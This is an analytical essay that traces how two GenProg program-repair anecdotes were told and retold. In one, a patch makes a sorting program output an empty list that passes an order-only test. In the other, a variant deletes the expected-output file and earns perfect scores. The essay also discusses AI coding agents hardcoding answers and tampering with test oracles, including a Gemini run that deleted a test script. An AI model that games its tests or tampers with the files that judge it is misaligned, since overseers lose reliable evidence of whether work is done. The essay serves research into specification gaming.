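# The origin and retelling of two GenProg stories: the empty sorted list and the deleted expected-output file

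## How GenProg repairs a program, and what the two stories say

GenProg is a research tool that repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution. It makes small random edits to copies of a program, keeps the copies that pass the most tests, and repeats the process until one copy passes them all. Computer scientists at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico first published the method in 2009. Two stories about GenProg have since become standard examples of a machine that meets a goal as stated without doing what people intended.

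In the sorting story, a laboratory tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in ascending order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, and the tests passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In the deleted-file story, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One of the evolved programs deleted that file when it ran. With the file gone, the program got a perfect score, although it was still broken.

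*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs, tells both stories in roughly this form, which is the one later writers most often repeat. Some of those writers use the stories as evidence. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which presents a benchmark that measures how often AI coding agents cheat on their tests, cites the sorting story as perhaps the first recorded case of such cheating in programming. Its source is the slides of a talk by Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, titled *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). The paper's one-sentence version also describes GenProg as "tasked with sorting a list", when its job was to repair a program that sorts. That error does little harm, but anyone citing the story as a first recorded case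 should know whether it rests on a documented experiment or on a few lines of a slide.

### The search, step by step

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes the original algorithm. The user supplies the source code of a C program, a few tests that it passes (the "positive" tests) and at least one that it fails (the "negative" test). The positive tests represent everything the program must keep doing, and the negative test represents the bug. GenProg receives no other description of what the program should do.

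GenProg first narrows down where to edit, a step called fault localisation. It adds logging to the program, runs the tests and records which statements each test reaches. (A statement here is a unit such as an assignment, a function call, a loop or an `if` with its contents.) A statement that only the negative test reaches gets a weight of 1. If a positive test reaches it too, the weight drops to 0.01 or, in a second setting, to 0. Statements that the negative test never reaches stay as they are. The weight is the probability that the search will consider editing the statement, so nearly all the edits fall on code that runs only when the bug appears. When Weimer and colleagues left out the weighting from positive tests, the search failed every time on one small example program.

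GenProg can make only three kinds of edit, which it chooses among with equal probability: deleting a statement, inserting a copy of another statement after it, or swapping it with another statement. The inserted statement always comes from elsewhere in the same program. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues write in *GenProg*, their fuller account of 2012, that the tool "does not invent new code". This restriction rests on the assumption that a program that omits a check in one place probably performs it properly elsewhere.

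GenProg keeps a population of 40 edited copies (variants) of the program. In each generation, it discards the variants that score zero and picks parents from the rest, favoring high scorers. It then combines parents by crossover, which cuts the list of editable statements at a random point and swaps everything after it. Unusually for this kind of search, the second parent is always the original program. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* that this "crossing back" is a safeguard, because some edits do irretrievable damage and the original brings back working code. GenProg then randomly edits the parents and offspring again.

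The score that drives all this is the fitness function. For a variant P it is a weighted count of tests passed:

fitness(P) = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

The weights 1 and 10 are the ones Weimer and colleagues used in 2009. Le Goues and colleagues kept them in 2012, and described them as a heuristic choice that reflects their intuition that the score should emphasise repairing the fault. A variant that does not compile scores zero, and in the 2009 experiments nearly a third of all variants did not compile. (Lehman and colleagues describe the fitness function simply as the number of tests passed. That drops the weighting but makes no difference to either story, because a variant reaches the maximum only by passing everything.)

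The search stops as soon as one variant passes every test. If none does within ten generations, GenProg starts again with slightly different settings and runs for up to ten more generations. If that run also finds no repair, the trial counts as a failure.

A successful variant usually contains many edits that have no effect or that the fix does not need. GenProg therefore lists the differences between the variant and the original program and discards them until removing any one of those left would make a test fail. In the 2009 experiments, on ten C programs totaling about 63,000 lines, the final patches averaged four lines. Trimming also relies only on the test suite, so a harmful edit will survive if the patch needs it to pass and no test detects the harm.

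### A worked example

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with a short program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. It works by repeated subtraction, and in outline it runs like this:

```
if a is 0: print b
while b is not 0:
    if a is greater than b: take b away from a
    otherwise: take a away from b
print a, then exit
```

When a is 0, the program correctly prints b, but instead of stopping it enters the loop and subtracts 0 from b forever. The negative test is gcd(0,55), which should print 55 and terminate. A suitable positive test is gcd(1071,1029), which should print 21.

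Only the negative test reaches the line that prints b, so GenProg concentrates its edits there. Inserting a copy of the `exit(0)` statement that already ends the program directly after that line is enough to fix the bug. In the paper's example, the successful variant also contains an unnecessary subtraction, which the trimming step removes.

Now take a much worse candidate, which Weimer and colleagues also discuss. It throws away the whole calculation, prints b and exits. On gcd(0,55) it prints 55 and terminates, as the test requires. On gcd(1071,1029) it prints 1029. The formula gives these scores:

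| Program | gcd(0,55) only (maximum 10) | with gcd(1071,1029) added (maximum 11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with the bug | 0 | 1 |
| Prints b and exits | 10 | 10 |
| Real repair | 10 | 11 |

With the negative test alone, the useless variant would get the same full score as the real repair, and the search would stop at whichever it found first. Useless variants are also easy to reach. If the copied `exit(0)` goes one place later, after the whole `if` instead of inside it, the program still passes gcd(0,55) but prints nothing unless a is 0.

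The positive test separates the two, 11 points to 10, which keeps the search from ending with the useless variant. That variant still far outscores the original program, 10 points to 1, so the search is more likely to breed from it.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. For their experiments on this program, Weimer and colleagues wrote five positive tests by hand, which raises the maximum score to 15. If all five had been like gcd(10,5) or gcd(12,4), where the second number divides the first, the correct answer would always be b, and the variant that prints b and exits would score 15 out of 15.

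Weimer and colleagues deliberately produced the same behavior in real software. The web server nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. With six positive tests, one of them a POST request, GenProg produced a patch that closed the hole and kept POST working by routing the data through another part of the server that checked its length. When Weimer and colleagues removed the POST test and ran the search again, the new patch closed the hole by disabling POST altogether, so that every such request got an error page. They concluded that the technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test covers it. In the code formatter indent, for instance, no test covered ordinary C comments, and the patch fixed an infinite loop by removing the handling of those comments.

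### Weak oracles and alterable harnesses

Some vocabulary is needed to say what went wrong in each story, because different things did. Forrest and colleagues define a test case as an input together with an "oracle comparator function", and a program P passes the test T exactly when

T_oracle(P(T_input)) = pass

The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as correct. The test harness is the set of scripts that run a variant, collect its output and apply the oracle.

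A plausible patch passes all the supplied tests, and a correct patch also does what the developers wanted. Qi, Long and colleagues audited GenProg's published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They used a stricter definition of "plausible", which requires the patched program to give the correct output for every input in the test suite, so passing a poorly written test script is not enough. Le Goues and colleagues, who created GenProg, define a repair less strictly, as a set of code changes that causes a program to pass a set of tests. By that definition, the empty list in the sorting story was a repair.

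In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this wider term for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Both GenProg stories fit the definition if they happened as told.

The sorting story is about a weak oracle. An order-only test accepts a list when no number in it is smaller than the one before it, so an empty list passes, as does a list with a single number. The harness runs and applies this rule correctly, but the rule omits the other half of sorting, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. The weakness in the gcd example was different, because the oracle there was sound and the inputs were too few. An order-only test needs a better rule rather than more inputs, since an empty list is in order whatever the input was.

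In the deleted-file story, the rule may be strict, requiring the output to match the stored answer. The formula above no longer describes the situation, because the oracle's verdict depends on both the program's output and a reference file on disk, and the program under test can change that file. If the file is missing, the harness might report an error or might find no difference and award a pass, depending on how it was written. The damage also spreads further than with a weak oracle. An empty list earns a pass only for the variant that returns it, but in the version that Lehman and colleagues give, the deletion also gave perfect scores to the rest of the population. The remedy is to isolate the tested program from the files used to judge it, since a stricter oracle would not prevent the deletion.

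In 2009, GenProg's creators, Weimer and colleagues, advised running the tests inside a virtual machine or a similar sandbox, since a program that removes a temporary file could in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. They were warning about safety and did not mention that a program might affect its own score. Qi and colleagues documented a case where this could happen in their audit. One of the programs in GenProg's later experiments was the PHP interpreter, and its developers' test script was itself written in PHP. GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so each patch could alter the behaviour of the script that was supposed to judge it. If the patch made the script crash in a certain way, the harness recorded a pass.

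Researchers who study today's coding agents make a similar distinction. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests, stored reference files and expected outputs, from code written to suit the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues likewise separate hardcoded answers from a modified testing procedure. In a few of their runs, Google's Gemini deleted the test script, but only after its solution had passed, and the solutions were correct. They recorded this as undesirable behaviour rather than reward hacking because the deletion had gained the agent nothing. By that standard, the deleted-file story is an example of gaming only if the deletion changed the score.

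### A search, not a trained agent

Comparisons with coding agents can mislead because GenProg is not one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking for a policy, a system that has learned from rewards how to act. The policy earns a high reward without completing the intended task, and training then reinforces whatever earned it. GenProg has no policy and trains nothing. It generates random edits within the limits set by fault localisation and uses a score to select which results to keep. The search produces a patch but leaves GenProg unchanged, so exploiting a bad test once does not make it more likely to exploit the same test on another program.

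GenProg evolves candidate fixes. In the 2009 version, each candidate was a complete program, stored as a tree of statements. Later versions store only the list of edits, a change that *ARJA* (2017), a paper on a repair tool for Java, attributes to the need to handle larger programs. The project's web page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, describes the candidates as sequences of edits to source code. GenProg applies each sequence to the original program and scores the result by running the tests.

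When someone writes that GenProg "found a loophole" or "decided" to delete the answers, the verb describes the outcome, not a process inside the tool. No part of GenProg represents the test file as an obstacle or the empty list as a trick. A random edit happened to produce a program that passed the tests, so the search stopped. Successful trials in the 2009 experiments needed only about 37 test-suite evaluations on average, which shows how short the search for a passing program can be.

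## What Weimer's 2013 keynote slides say

Both stories first appear in a talk Weimer gave at SSBSE, a symposium on applying search methods such as GenProg's to software engineering, held in St. Petersburg from 24 to 26 August 2013. Each story takes up one slide. No recording of the talk or notes from a listener have surfaced, so the evidence is the slide deck. It has 87 slides for an hour-long talk, and many of them repeat the previous slide with a line or two added.

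Weimer begins with the state of program repair and ends by asking his colleagues for better tests, shared benchmarks and more studies with human subjects. A series of slides in the middle, called "Lessons Learned" and marked in his outline as "the fun part", covers what had gone wrong with GenProg and includes both stories.

### Slides 45 and 46

The sorting story is on slide 45, under the heading "Test Quality (2)". Weimer introduces it as an MIT Lincoln Labs test of GenProg on "sort". (MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a research centre that MIT runs for the US Department of Defense.) He writes that the tests were "the output of sort is in sorted order" and that GenProg's fix was "always output the empty set". He adds in brackets that more tests produce a higher-quality repair.

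The deleted-file story follows on slide 46, under "Test Framework". Weimer places it among GenProg's "binary / assembly repairs". He describes the tests as "compare your-output.txt to trusted-output.txt" and the fix as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing". Below that he adds the saying "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Slide 45 has about thirty words under its heading, and slide 46 has about twenty.

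Weimer credits the sorting experiment to Lincoln Labs and does not mention whether anyone from his own group took part, so he may be repeating what the laboratory told him. He names no outside party in the deleted-file story, which presumably happened during his group's own work. That would make him a closer witness to it.

The GenProg of the 2009 paper edits statements of C source code, but the group also built versions that edit a program after compilation, either as assembly code (the processor's instructions in readable form) or as the finished executable file. The words "binary / assembly" in Weimer's first line place the deleted-file incident in this later-stage editing work, rather than among GenProg's well-known repairs of C source code.

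When Weimer says that more tests give a better repair, he must mean tests that check something other than order, such as whether the output is as long as the input. Adding more tests that check only order would not change the result.

### Test text or paraphrase

The quoted phrases are almost certainly Weimer's descriptions of tests and patches rather than their actual text. A GenProg patch is a set of code edits, not an English sentence like "always output the empty set". Weimer uses quotation marks loosely throughout the deck. He opens the lessons by joking that automated repair is a "whiny child" who gets into the bathtub as told but doesn't wash, and he puts the child's excuse in quotation marks. He does the same with "Don't do X" and "Always do D", his stand-ins for candidate repairs in general.

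His later teaching slides settle the point for one of the stories. Weimer moved from Virginia to Michigan and kept both stories in his lectures there. The University of Michigan's *Automated Program Repair* lecture of 2021 repeats the two slides word for word. It even keeps a typing error from 2013, a missing "to" in the bathtub joke. The 2022 lecture, also in the University of Michigan's *Automated Program Repair* series, corrects the error and rewords both stories. (That deck is a separate line of revision, and University of Michigan slides with the same opening go back to 2018.)

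| | 2013 keynote and 2021 lecture | 2022 lecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Lincoln Labs did | a "test" of GenProg | an "evaluation" of GenProg |
| Remark on the sorting story | more tests give a better repair | the same, with a pointer to "design-by-contract" |
| Setting of the deleted-file story | "binary / assembly repairs" | "Another GenProg example" |
| Files in the comparison | your-output.txt, trusted-output.txt | yours.txt, trusted.txt |
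| Moral of the deleted-file story | "Garbage In, Garbage Out" | "perverse incentives" |

The file names changed but stayed in quotation marks. Whatever the real file was called, "trusted-output.txt" is best read as a description of its role, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a name from a log or script.

The quoted test in the sorting story did not change between versions, but this proves little, since Weimer may have just liked the sentence. A one-line summary could fully describe a test that checks only order, but it could also have left out a second check that was irrelevant to the joke. A check that the program exits normally would be consistent with the story, but an empty list would fail a check on the number of items in the output unless the input was also empty.

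"Empty set" is also imprecise, because a sorting program produces a list. The phrase could mean a program that prints nothing, a program that prints a blank line, or a function that returns an empty array.

The reference to design by contract improves on the 2013 remark. In design by contract, each routine has explicit conditions that must hold before and after it runs. For a sorting routine, the condition afterwards would normally require the output to contain the same elements as the input, which a test of order alone doesn't check.

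### What Weimer leaves out

Weimer gives no date for either incident. He does not identify the programs, unless "sort" is a name. It could be the standard Unix utility, since the previous slide has the program names "gcd, nullhttpd" in the same position, or it could mean any program that sorts. He does not describe the bug that GenProg was supposed to fix or show the patches. He also does not say how many tests there were, who wrote them or how many times anyone ran the search, or explain why a comparison with a deleted file would count as a pass.

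GenProg first appeared in print in 2009, so the Lincoln Labs test probably took place between then and August 2013. The first paper on the assembly version dates from 2010, which suggests that the expected-output file was deleted within a similar or slightly shorter period. GenProg needs at least one failing test to begin, so the sorting program must have failed at least one test before the repair. If the order check was the only test, the program either put something out of order or crashed.

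It is also unclear whether GenProg returned these programs as finished repairs or produced them during a search. Weimer's wording suggests finished repairs. He writes "GenProg's fix" in both stories, as he does for the nullhttpd patch his group had published, but "GenProg has created" for odd programs that turned up during a search. I would not put much weight on this, because a speaker who wants to make the audience laugh may call any intermediate variant a fix.

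### The lessons on either side

The slide just before the sorting story covers a case that Weimer's group had already published, the loss of POST in nullhttpd, so we can check his accuracy against the publication. Weimer labels it "GenProg Day 1". There were five tests, such as fetching the front page, and one bug, which let an attacker take over the server through POST. GenProg's fix removed POST. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

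The program, the counts and both outcomes match the 2009 paper, but the order of events differs. In the paper, the good repair came first, and the group then removed the POST test on purpose. An undated talk by Weimer and colleagues, from after the paper had won its first awards, also describes what happens when the POST test "is omitted". On the 2013 slide, the bad repair comes first, and adding the sixth test fixes the problem. Both versions could be true if the group found the problem by accident early on and later reproduced it in a controlled experiment. Still, this is the only lesson that the group also published in detail, and the comparison suggests that Weimer's summaries are reliable about what GenProg produced but less reliable about the order of events.

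Two slides after the deleted-file story, the keynote describes a failure in the software that runs the tests. When one Unix program starts another, the operating system reports how the second one ended as a single number. Some bits of that number hold the exit code, where 0 means success, and others hold the signal that killed the program, if one did. The first program has to shift and mask the bits to separate the two. On Linux, for example, an illegal memory access (a segmentation fault) is signal 11 and can leave the number 11. A script that shifts this number eight places to the right to get the exit code, without checking the lower bits first, gets 0 and records a success.

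Weimer writes that the test harness for PHP, a programming language for websites, and GenProg's wrapper around that harness "disagreed on this bit shifting". He does not specify which shift went wrong. GenProg produced a version of PHP that always crashed, and the crash registered as a passed test. Qi and colleagues independently documented the same weakness when they audited GenProg's patches two years later. Of the examples on the slides, this is the most similar to the deleted-file story, because in both cases a broken program passes due to a fault in the harness, not a lenient rule about its output.

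In a 2022 lecture at the University of Michigan, Weimer, who was there for the original work, cut the PHP case to half a line, in which programs always crash "to avoid bad output checks". He kept the behaviour from his 2013 keynote but changed the explanation. A program that crashes at once prints nothing, so a test that looks only for forbidden output finds none, whether or not the exit code is misread.

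A slide on sandboxing lists programs that affected the machine they ran on. The best known slept forever. GenProg's harness caught infinite loops by measuring processor time, and a sleeping program uses almost none, so it could hang indefinitely without reaching the limit. Weimer does not claim that any of the sleeping programs passed a test suite. Other programs killed the shell that had started them, or took so much memory that Linux began killing processes at random, including GenProg. Some sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose cloud servers the group rented, warned them about spam. Deleting a file in the working directory is a modest side effect by comparison, so the list makes the deleted-file story easier to believe, though Weimer is the source for both.

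On slide 69, Weimer advises people to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass a test before they give it to a repair tool. He gives two examples of bad tests. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, which both the empty program and the crashing one do. The other passes any program whose output lacks a certain bad string, so a program that prints nothing passes.

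The first of those questions would have immediately exposed the flawed test in the sorting story, but not the one in the deleted-file story. While the reference file is in place, an empty program fails the comparison unless the correct output is also empty. The flaw appears only when a program removes the file, which none of the three programs on Weimer's list does. He names no safeguard for this case, although the sandboxing slide suggests a relevant approach.

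### Testimony with a moral

Weimer introduces the lessons by announcing that it is time for the "seamy underbelly" of the field. His abstract in the proceedings promised a frank discussion of mistakes only if time permitted, so he may not have reached these slides in St. Petersburg. The slides are notes for a speaker, so he could have supplied the program, the date and the name of his contact at Lincoln Labs out loud.

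There are decent reasons to believe Weimer. He helped create GenProg, and he was speaking to specialists who knew the tool or built competing ones. He named a laboratory whose staff could have contradicted him. The stories also make his own software look bad, and people seldom invent such stories about their work.

That last reason is weaker than it looks, because the moral lets the software off. Weimer sums up his view in a formula on slide 58:

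Repair_Quality = min(Technique, Test Suite)

A repair is only as good as the repair method or the tests, whichever is weaker. In both stories the weaker part is the test suite, as "Garbage In, Garbage Out" implies. Weimer goes on to say on the slide that the field currently trusts whoever supplies the tests, and he wants researchers to measure those tests or generate better ones. The sorting story illustrates this need almost perfectly. That gives him no motive to make it up, but it does give him good reason to pick the most extreme case and leave out complicating details. The slides therefore can't be used to estimate how often GenProg behaved like this.

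### Traces before and after the keynote

Weimer may have told the stories aloud before he put them on a slide. In 2011, while still at Virginia, he gave a lecture on GenProg whose slides are now among the University of Michigan's *Automated Program Repair* materials. The slides contain neither story, but they end with a list of seven "possible stories" for discussion. One is "Early experimental result problems", which is too vague to link to either story.

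The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Generic and Automated Runtime Program Repair* (2012) is a more promising place to look. It is the final report on a grant that Weimer and his collaborator Stephanie Forrest held from November 2010 to May 2012, and it covers the assembly and executable versions of GenProg. One of the test programs is a 72-line merge sort in C that mishandled duplicate inputs. The researchers ran the search 100 times on each form of the program, with up to 5,000 evaluations per run. GenProg found a repair in 54 runs on the source code, 100 on the assembly code and 84 on the executable.

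The repair sensibly replaced an `if` statement with its `else` branch. In the executable, deleting a single comparison instruction was enough. The researchers had added this program to try out a new fault localisation method on something whose tests reach every statement and every branch. The report doesn't mention empty output, a deleted reference file or Lincoln Labs. It shows that the group was running GenProg on a sorting program and on assembly code before the keynote, so the setting of both stories was ordinary for them, but citing the merge sort as the Lincoln Labs experiment would be a mistake.

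After the keynote, the obvious occasion for a fuller account was *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* (2019), the ten-year award talk that Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues gave at the conference where GenProg debuted. The title is the moral of both stories, and the abstract describes the talk as a "behind-the-scenes exploration" of struggles and successes. According to Le Goues, in *Talks and Misc Links*, a technical mishap spoiled the recording, so only the slides remain.

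Weimer's own citations more strongly suggest that neither incident appeared in his papers. In the 2022 lecture, he cites a published paper for repairing assembly code and executables. The University of Michigan slides cite only the 2013 keynote for the deleted file and give no reference for the sorting story.

GenProg's creators also did not use the stories when they next wrote about bad repairs at length. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on the project and concede that a program can always satisfy a partial specification without doing what its developers want. Their main example is a patch for the directory server openldap that removed a faulty loop, which limited a type of request tag to values up to 127. They name the program, describe the attack that the patch stopped, compare the patch with the developers' own fix and explain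 that the limit did no harm because openldap defines only 30 such tags.

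## What the 2018 survey of surprising evolution added

Five years after the keynote, Lehman and colleagues retold both stories in much more detail. Their passage, "Creative Program Repair", is part of a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures that surprised their makers. Some of its details that are not on Weimer's slides may come from people who remembered the experiments, while others look like a writer's additions to a terse joke.

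### How the collection came together

Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune of Uber AI Labs organised the collection with Dusan Misevic, who worked at a research centre in Paris. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes inside computers. They received about 90 submissions, selected some of them, and made everyone who contributed to those a co-author of the paper, an arrangement they copied from an earlier project by Tim Taylor.

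Until then, most such stories had spread by word of mouth, and Lehman and colleagues mention their use as "comic relief during talks". That fairly describes the part of the keynote that Weimer billed as "the fun part". The organisers wanted a written record because oral tradition is prone to error and loss. They also hoped to persuade biologists, who often dismiss digital evolution as "only a simulation", that it is creative in its own right.

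A call for surprises attracts each laboratory's strangest results, and the organisers describe the ones they chose as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection therefore can't be used to judge how common such behaviour is, although the selection doesn't make any of the stories false. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "often uncovers clever loopholes" in human-written tests, but they support this with three examples and don't give a count.

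The survey's discussion helps explain why neither incident appeared in GenProg's research papers. According to the survey, papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if nobody had run any others, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. A failure that someone fixed in an afternoon would normally go unreported.

### "First-hand" and "fact-checked"

Three GenProg researchers are on the author list: Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and Eric Schulte. (The Anh Nguyen on the list is not ThanhVu Nguyen, a co-author of the first GenProg papers.) Given the rule about co-authorship, the three presumably supplied the material on program repair. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer also wrote *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), which extended GenProg's method from C source code to assembly code. Lehman and colleagues cite it for the deleted-file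 story, although it does not mention a deleted file.

For that story, the survey is partly a second statement by people close to the work. Weimer's slide places the incident among GenProg's binary and assembly repairs, and Schulte was the first author of the assembly paper, so he may well be the source of whatever is new. This is a guess, because the passage, "Creative Program Repair", names nobody. It also gives no date. Other passages in the collection include such details. One describes how Charles Ofria set up an experiment and what he tried when it went wrong, and another mentions that Robert Feldt evolved his aircraft brakes in 1997.

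The sorting story is less direct. MIT Lincoln Labs ran that evaluation, and none of the authors lists it as an affiliation. Unless Weimer, Forrest or Schulte took part in the laboratory's work, the account is second-hand, even though the abstract describes the collection as "first-hand accounts".

The abstract then says that the paper "thus serves as a written, fact-checked collection". The "thus" suggests that the checking consisted mainly of getting each story from the people involved and putting their names on the result. In the discussion, Lehman and colleagues say they wanted to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". But they describe only the call, the selection and the rule about authorship when explaining how they compiled the collection. They describe no procedure for checking facts, such as asking for logs or code, finding a second witness or contacting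 Lincoln Labs.

Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the anecdotes depend on experimenters' own reports of being surprised. The journal version adds that experimenters are well placed to give such reports. That is reasonable, but someone can accurately remember being surprised and still misremember details such as how many files were deleted. Both incidents were more than four years old by 2018, and possibly twice that.

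Readers can check some of the other anecdotes against earlier publications. For one about a search for underground rock layouts, Lehman and colleagues quote the expert's scathing verdict from a 1999 paper by Marc Schoenauer and others. Neither GenProg story includes such a quotation.

### What changed in the sorting story

Weimer told the sorting story in about thirty words, and Lehman and colleagues use about 75. The core is the same in both.

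Anyone who knew GenProg could have supplied most of the other details. The survey describes the program as "buggy" and says it "sometimes failed to correctly sort", which is the normal starting point for a GenProg repair. Weimer may have remembered this about the Lincoln Labs program, or a writer may have inferred it from how GenProg works.

The survey also describes the program's output as numbers. If that detail came from someone with first-hand knowledge, it bears on what Weimer meant by "sort" on his slide. The standard Unix utility `sort` arranges lines of text unless the user asks for numerical order, so a program that sorts numbers sounds more like a small exercise than the utility. But people who explain sorting to outsiders nearly always use numbers, and the survey's organisers were writing partly for biologists. There is no way to tell whether the program really sorted numbers or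 the detail was added to make the story easier to picture.

Lehman and colleagues write that "researchers created tests" for the evaluation, whereas Weimer does not say where the tests came from. This seems to mean that staff at Lincoln Labs wrote them, which is hard to square with the preceding explanation that strange repairs result from tests "written with human coders in mind". That explanation works well for a test suite that already existed, because its writers would not guard against an empty result that no programmer would submit. But people writing tests to evaluate GenProg would know that a machine would be submitting the code. They might still have written tests suited to human coders out of habit, or the detail could just be an expansion of Weimer's phrase "MIT Lincoln Labs test of GenProg".

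In the survey's words, the patch "entirely short-circuited" the program, which suggests that it made the program exit or return before doing any sorting. A misplaced copy of an exit statement could do this, as in the gcd example. Most programmers would also guess an early exit if they read only that the fix was to "always output the empty set". Without the patch itself, "entirely short-circuited" counts as inference. Changing "empty set" to "empty list" only corrects the terminology.

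Lehman and colleagues plainly embellish the story when they write that GenProg "found an easier solution" than a real repair, which implies that the search compared the two. At most, random edits are more likely to produce an empty output than a correct sort, so the search reaches the empty output sooner.

### A third anecdote as a control

The passage includes a third GenProg anecdote, which shows how much a slide could grow in the retelling. Weimer's slide about sandboxing has eleven words on programs that "sleep forever" to avoid CPU-usage tests for infinite loops. The survey's version has 39, and much of the increase is harmless explanation of why a sleeping program escapes such tests.

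Lehman and colleagues also change the story's meaning by making the limit on CPU time part of the fitness function, assigning the incident to "another project", and writing that GenProg produced the sleeping programs "in response" to the limit. Weimer's slide had listed them only as programs that caused trouble for the machine they ran on, but the survey uses them to illustrate how evolution finds loopholes in tests.

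The survey expanded the sorting story in much the same way, by adding explanation and a slight suggestion of purpose. Everything in its version could have come from the slide and a general knowledge of GenProg, so it adds little independent support for what Weimer had already said.

### What changed in the deleted-file story

The 2018 survey expanded the deleted-file story from about twenty words to about a hundred, adding events that readers could not infer from the slide.

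| Detail | Weimer's slide | Lehman and colleagues | Status of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | GenProg, "binary / assembly repairs" | "other experiments" | Omission |
| Scoring | Compare an output file with a trusted file | Reward a smaller difference from the target output | Unclear |
| Correct answers | One file | Several text files, all deleted by one program | Probably testimony |
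| Output of the program that deleted them | Nothing | No mention | Omission |
| Timing | No mention | After several generations | Unclear |
| Effect on other programs | No mention | Perfect scores for all its peers | Probably testimony |
| Discovery | No mention | Someone inspected the programs by hand | Unclear |
| Tone | "Garbage In, Garbage Out" | "suddenly and strangely", "rogue candidate" | Embellishment |

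The survey's most important addition is that other programs also received perfect scores. Weimer describes one program that benefited from its own trick, but in the survey, one program's deletion of the file changed the results of programs that had done nothing unusual. This explains how the researchers noticed, since a single perfect score looks like a successful repair but many look like a mistake. A writer who had only the slide would have had little reason to think of this detail, so it probably came from someone who was there or who had heard the story from someone who was.

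Lehman and colleagues first write that "many" perfect solutions appeared, but then that all the other programs received perfect scores after one deleted the files. "Many" is more likely, because any program that ran before the deletion would have had its output compared with the intact files.

This version also bears on whether GenProg returned the program as a finished repair. Weimer's phrase "GenProg's fix" suggests that it did. Lehman and colleagues describe a population in the middle of a search and mention no final patch. Their account is more specific, so the slide's wording seems to be shorthand. However, GenProg normally stops at the first variant that passes every test, so many variants could have perfect scores only if the search evaluated all or much of a generation before stopping.

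The timing is plausible, because Schulte and colleagues limited their runs to ten generations, which leaves room for "several". But it proves little, since any storyteller would write the same about an evolutionary search. The inspection by hand is also plausible but weak evidence, because other anecdotes in the collection describe a researcher taking a closer look at a score that seems too good. Peter Krcah's simulated creatures seemed to have improved their jumps nearly tenfold until he watched them and saw that they were somersaulting. People do discover such things by looking, so the repetition isn't suspicious in itself, but it also gave the writers a familiar way to fill in the middle of the story, which was missing from the slide.

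The scoring is the hardest detail to match to GenProg's published work. GenProg's usual fitness function counts tests passed, and Schulte and colleagues kept that approach in their assembly experiments. A score that rewards "minimizing the difference" from a target differs because it gives partial credit for an almost correct output. The group could have tried such a score in unpublished work. The incident may even have happened in an experiment unrelated to repair, since Lehman and colleagues do not name GenProg in this story and only Weimer's slide does so explicitly. Test scripts often compare two files with a program such as the Unix tool diff and record a pass if it reports no difference. The most likely explanation, though still a guess, is that someone remembered tests of that kind and described them as rewarding a smaller difference. That would agree with Weimer's verb, "compare".

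The change from one file to several is easier to accept. A suite of several tests would usually have an expected-output file for each test, so the single file on Weimer's slide was probably shorthand.

The survey's most consequential omission is "output nothing". In Weimer's version, the program printed nothing and the trusted file was gone, so a harness that treated a missing file as an empty one would have found a match. In the survey's version, other programs got perfect scores whatever they printed, so the missing files alone must have been enough. The two versions therefore imply different faults in the harness. Both can be true only if the program that deleted the files also printed nothing and its empty output did not affect the score.

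Leaving out the assembly setting is less serious, but it hides a useful clue. The only remaining trace of that setting is the citation of the 2010 paper. A reader who does not look up that paper will assume that GenProg was editing C source code, as it does in its best-known repairs.

### The happy ending

Lehman and colleagues end the passage on the three anecdotes by writing that "in all cases" changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually worked and "resulted in debugged, improved programs".

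Weimer claims much less. On the sorting slide, he remarks that more tests yield a better repair. This may mean that someone at Lincoln Labs tried adding tests, as his own group had with nullhttpd, or it may be general advice. He mentions no later success in his slides for the deleted file or the sleeping programs.

Protecting the answer files would make the scores reliable, but it would not guarantee that the next search found a repair. The group also did not overcome every problem of this sort. Schulte and colleagues left two programs out of their 2010 experiments because the test set-up did not sufficiently isolate badly behaved variants. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues, including Weimer and Forrest, defend a PHP patch that closed a security hole but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. They point out that the loss had no statistically detectable effect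 on the requests they replayed.

The organisers did not end every anecdote with the problem solved. In one, William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists he was working with corrected their model, the search then violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. So one of the GenProg researchers may have told the organisers that the problems were solved. But the sentence does not match the remedies to the problems, and it reads like a summary by someone who did not have those details. It is very weak evidence that GenProg later repaired the sorting program properly.

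### From preprint to journal

The preprint was in its fourth version by November 2019, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the paper in 2020. In the passage on program repair, "Lincoln Labs" became "Lincoln Lab", "since" became "as", and the punctuation of a few sentences changed. Every factual detail in both stories stayed the same, including the claim about improved programs.

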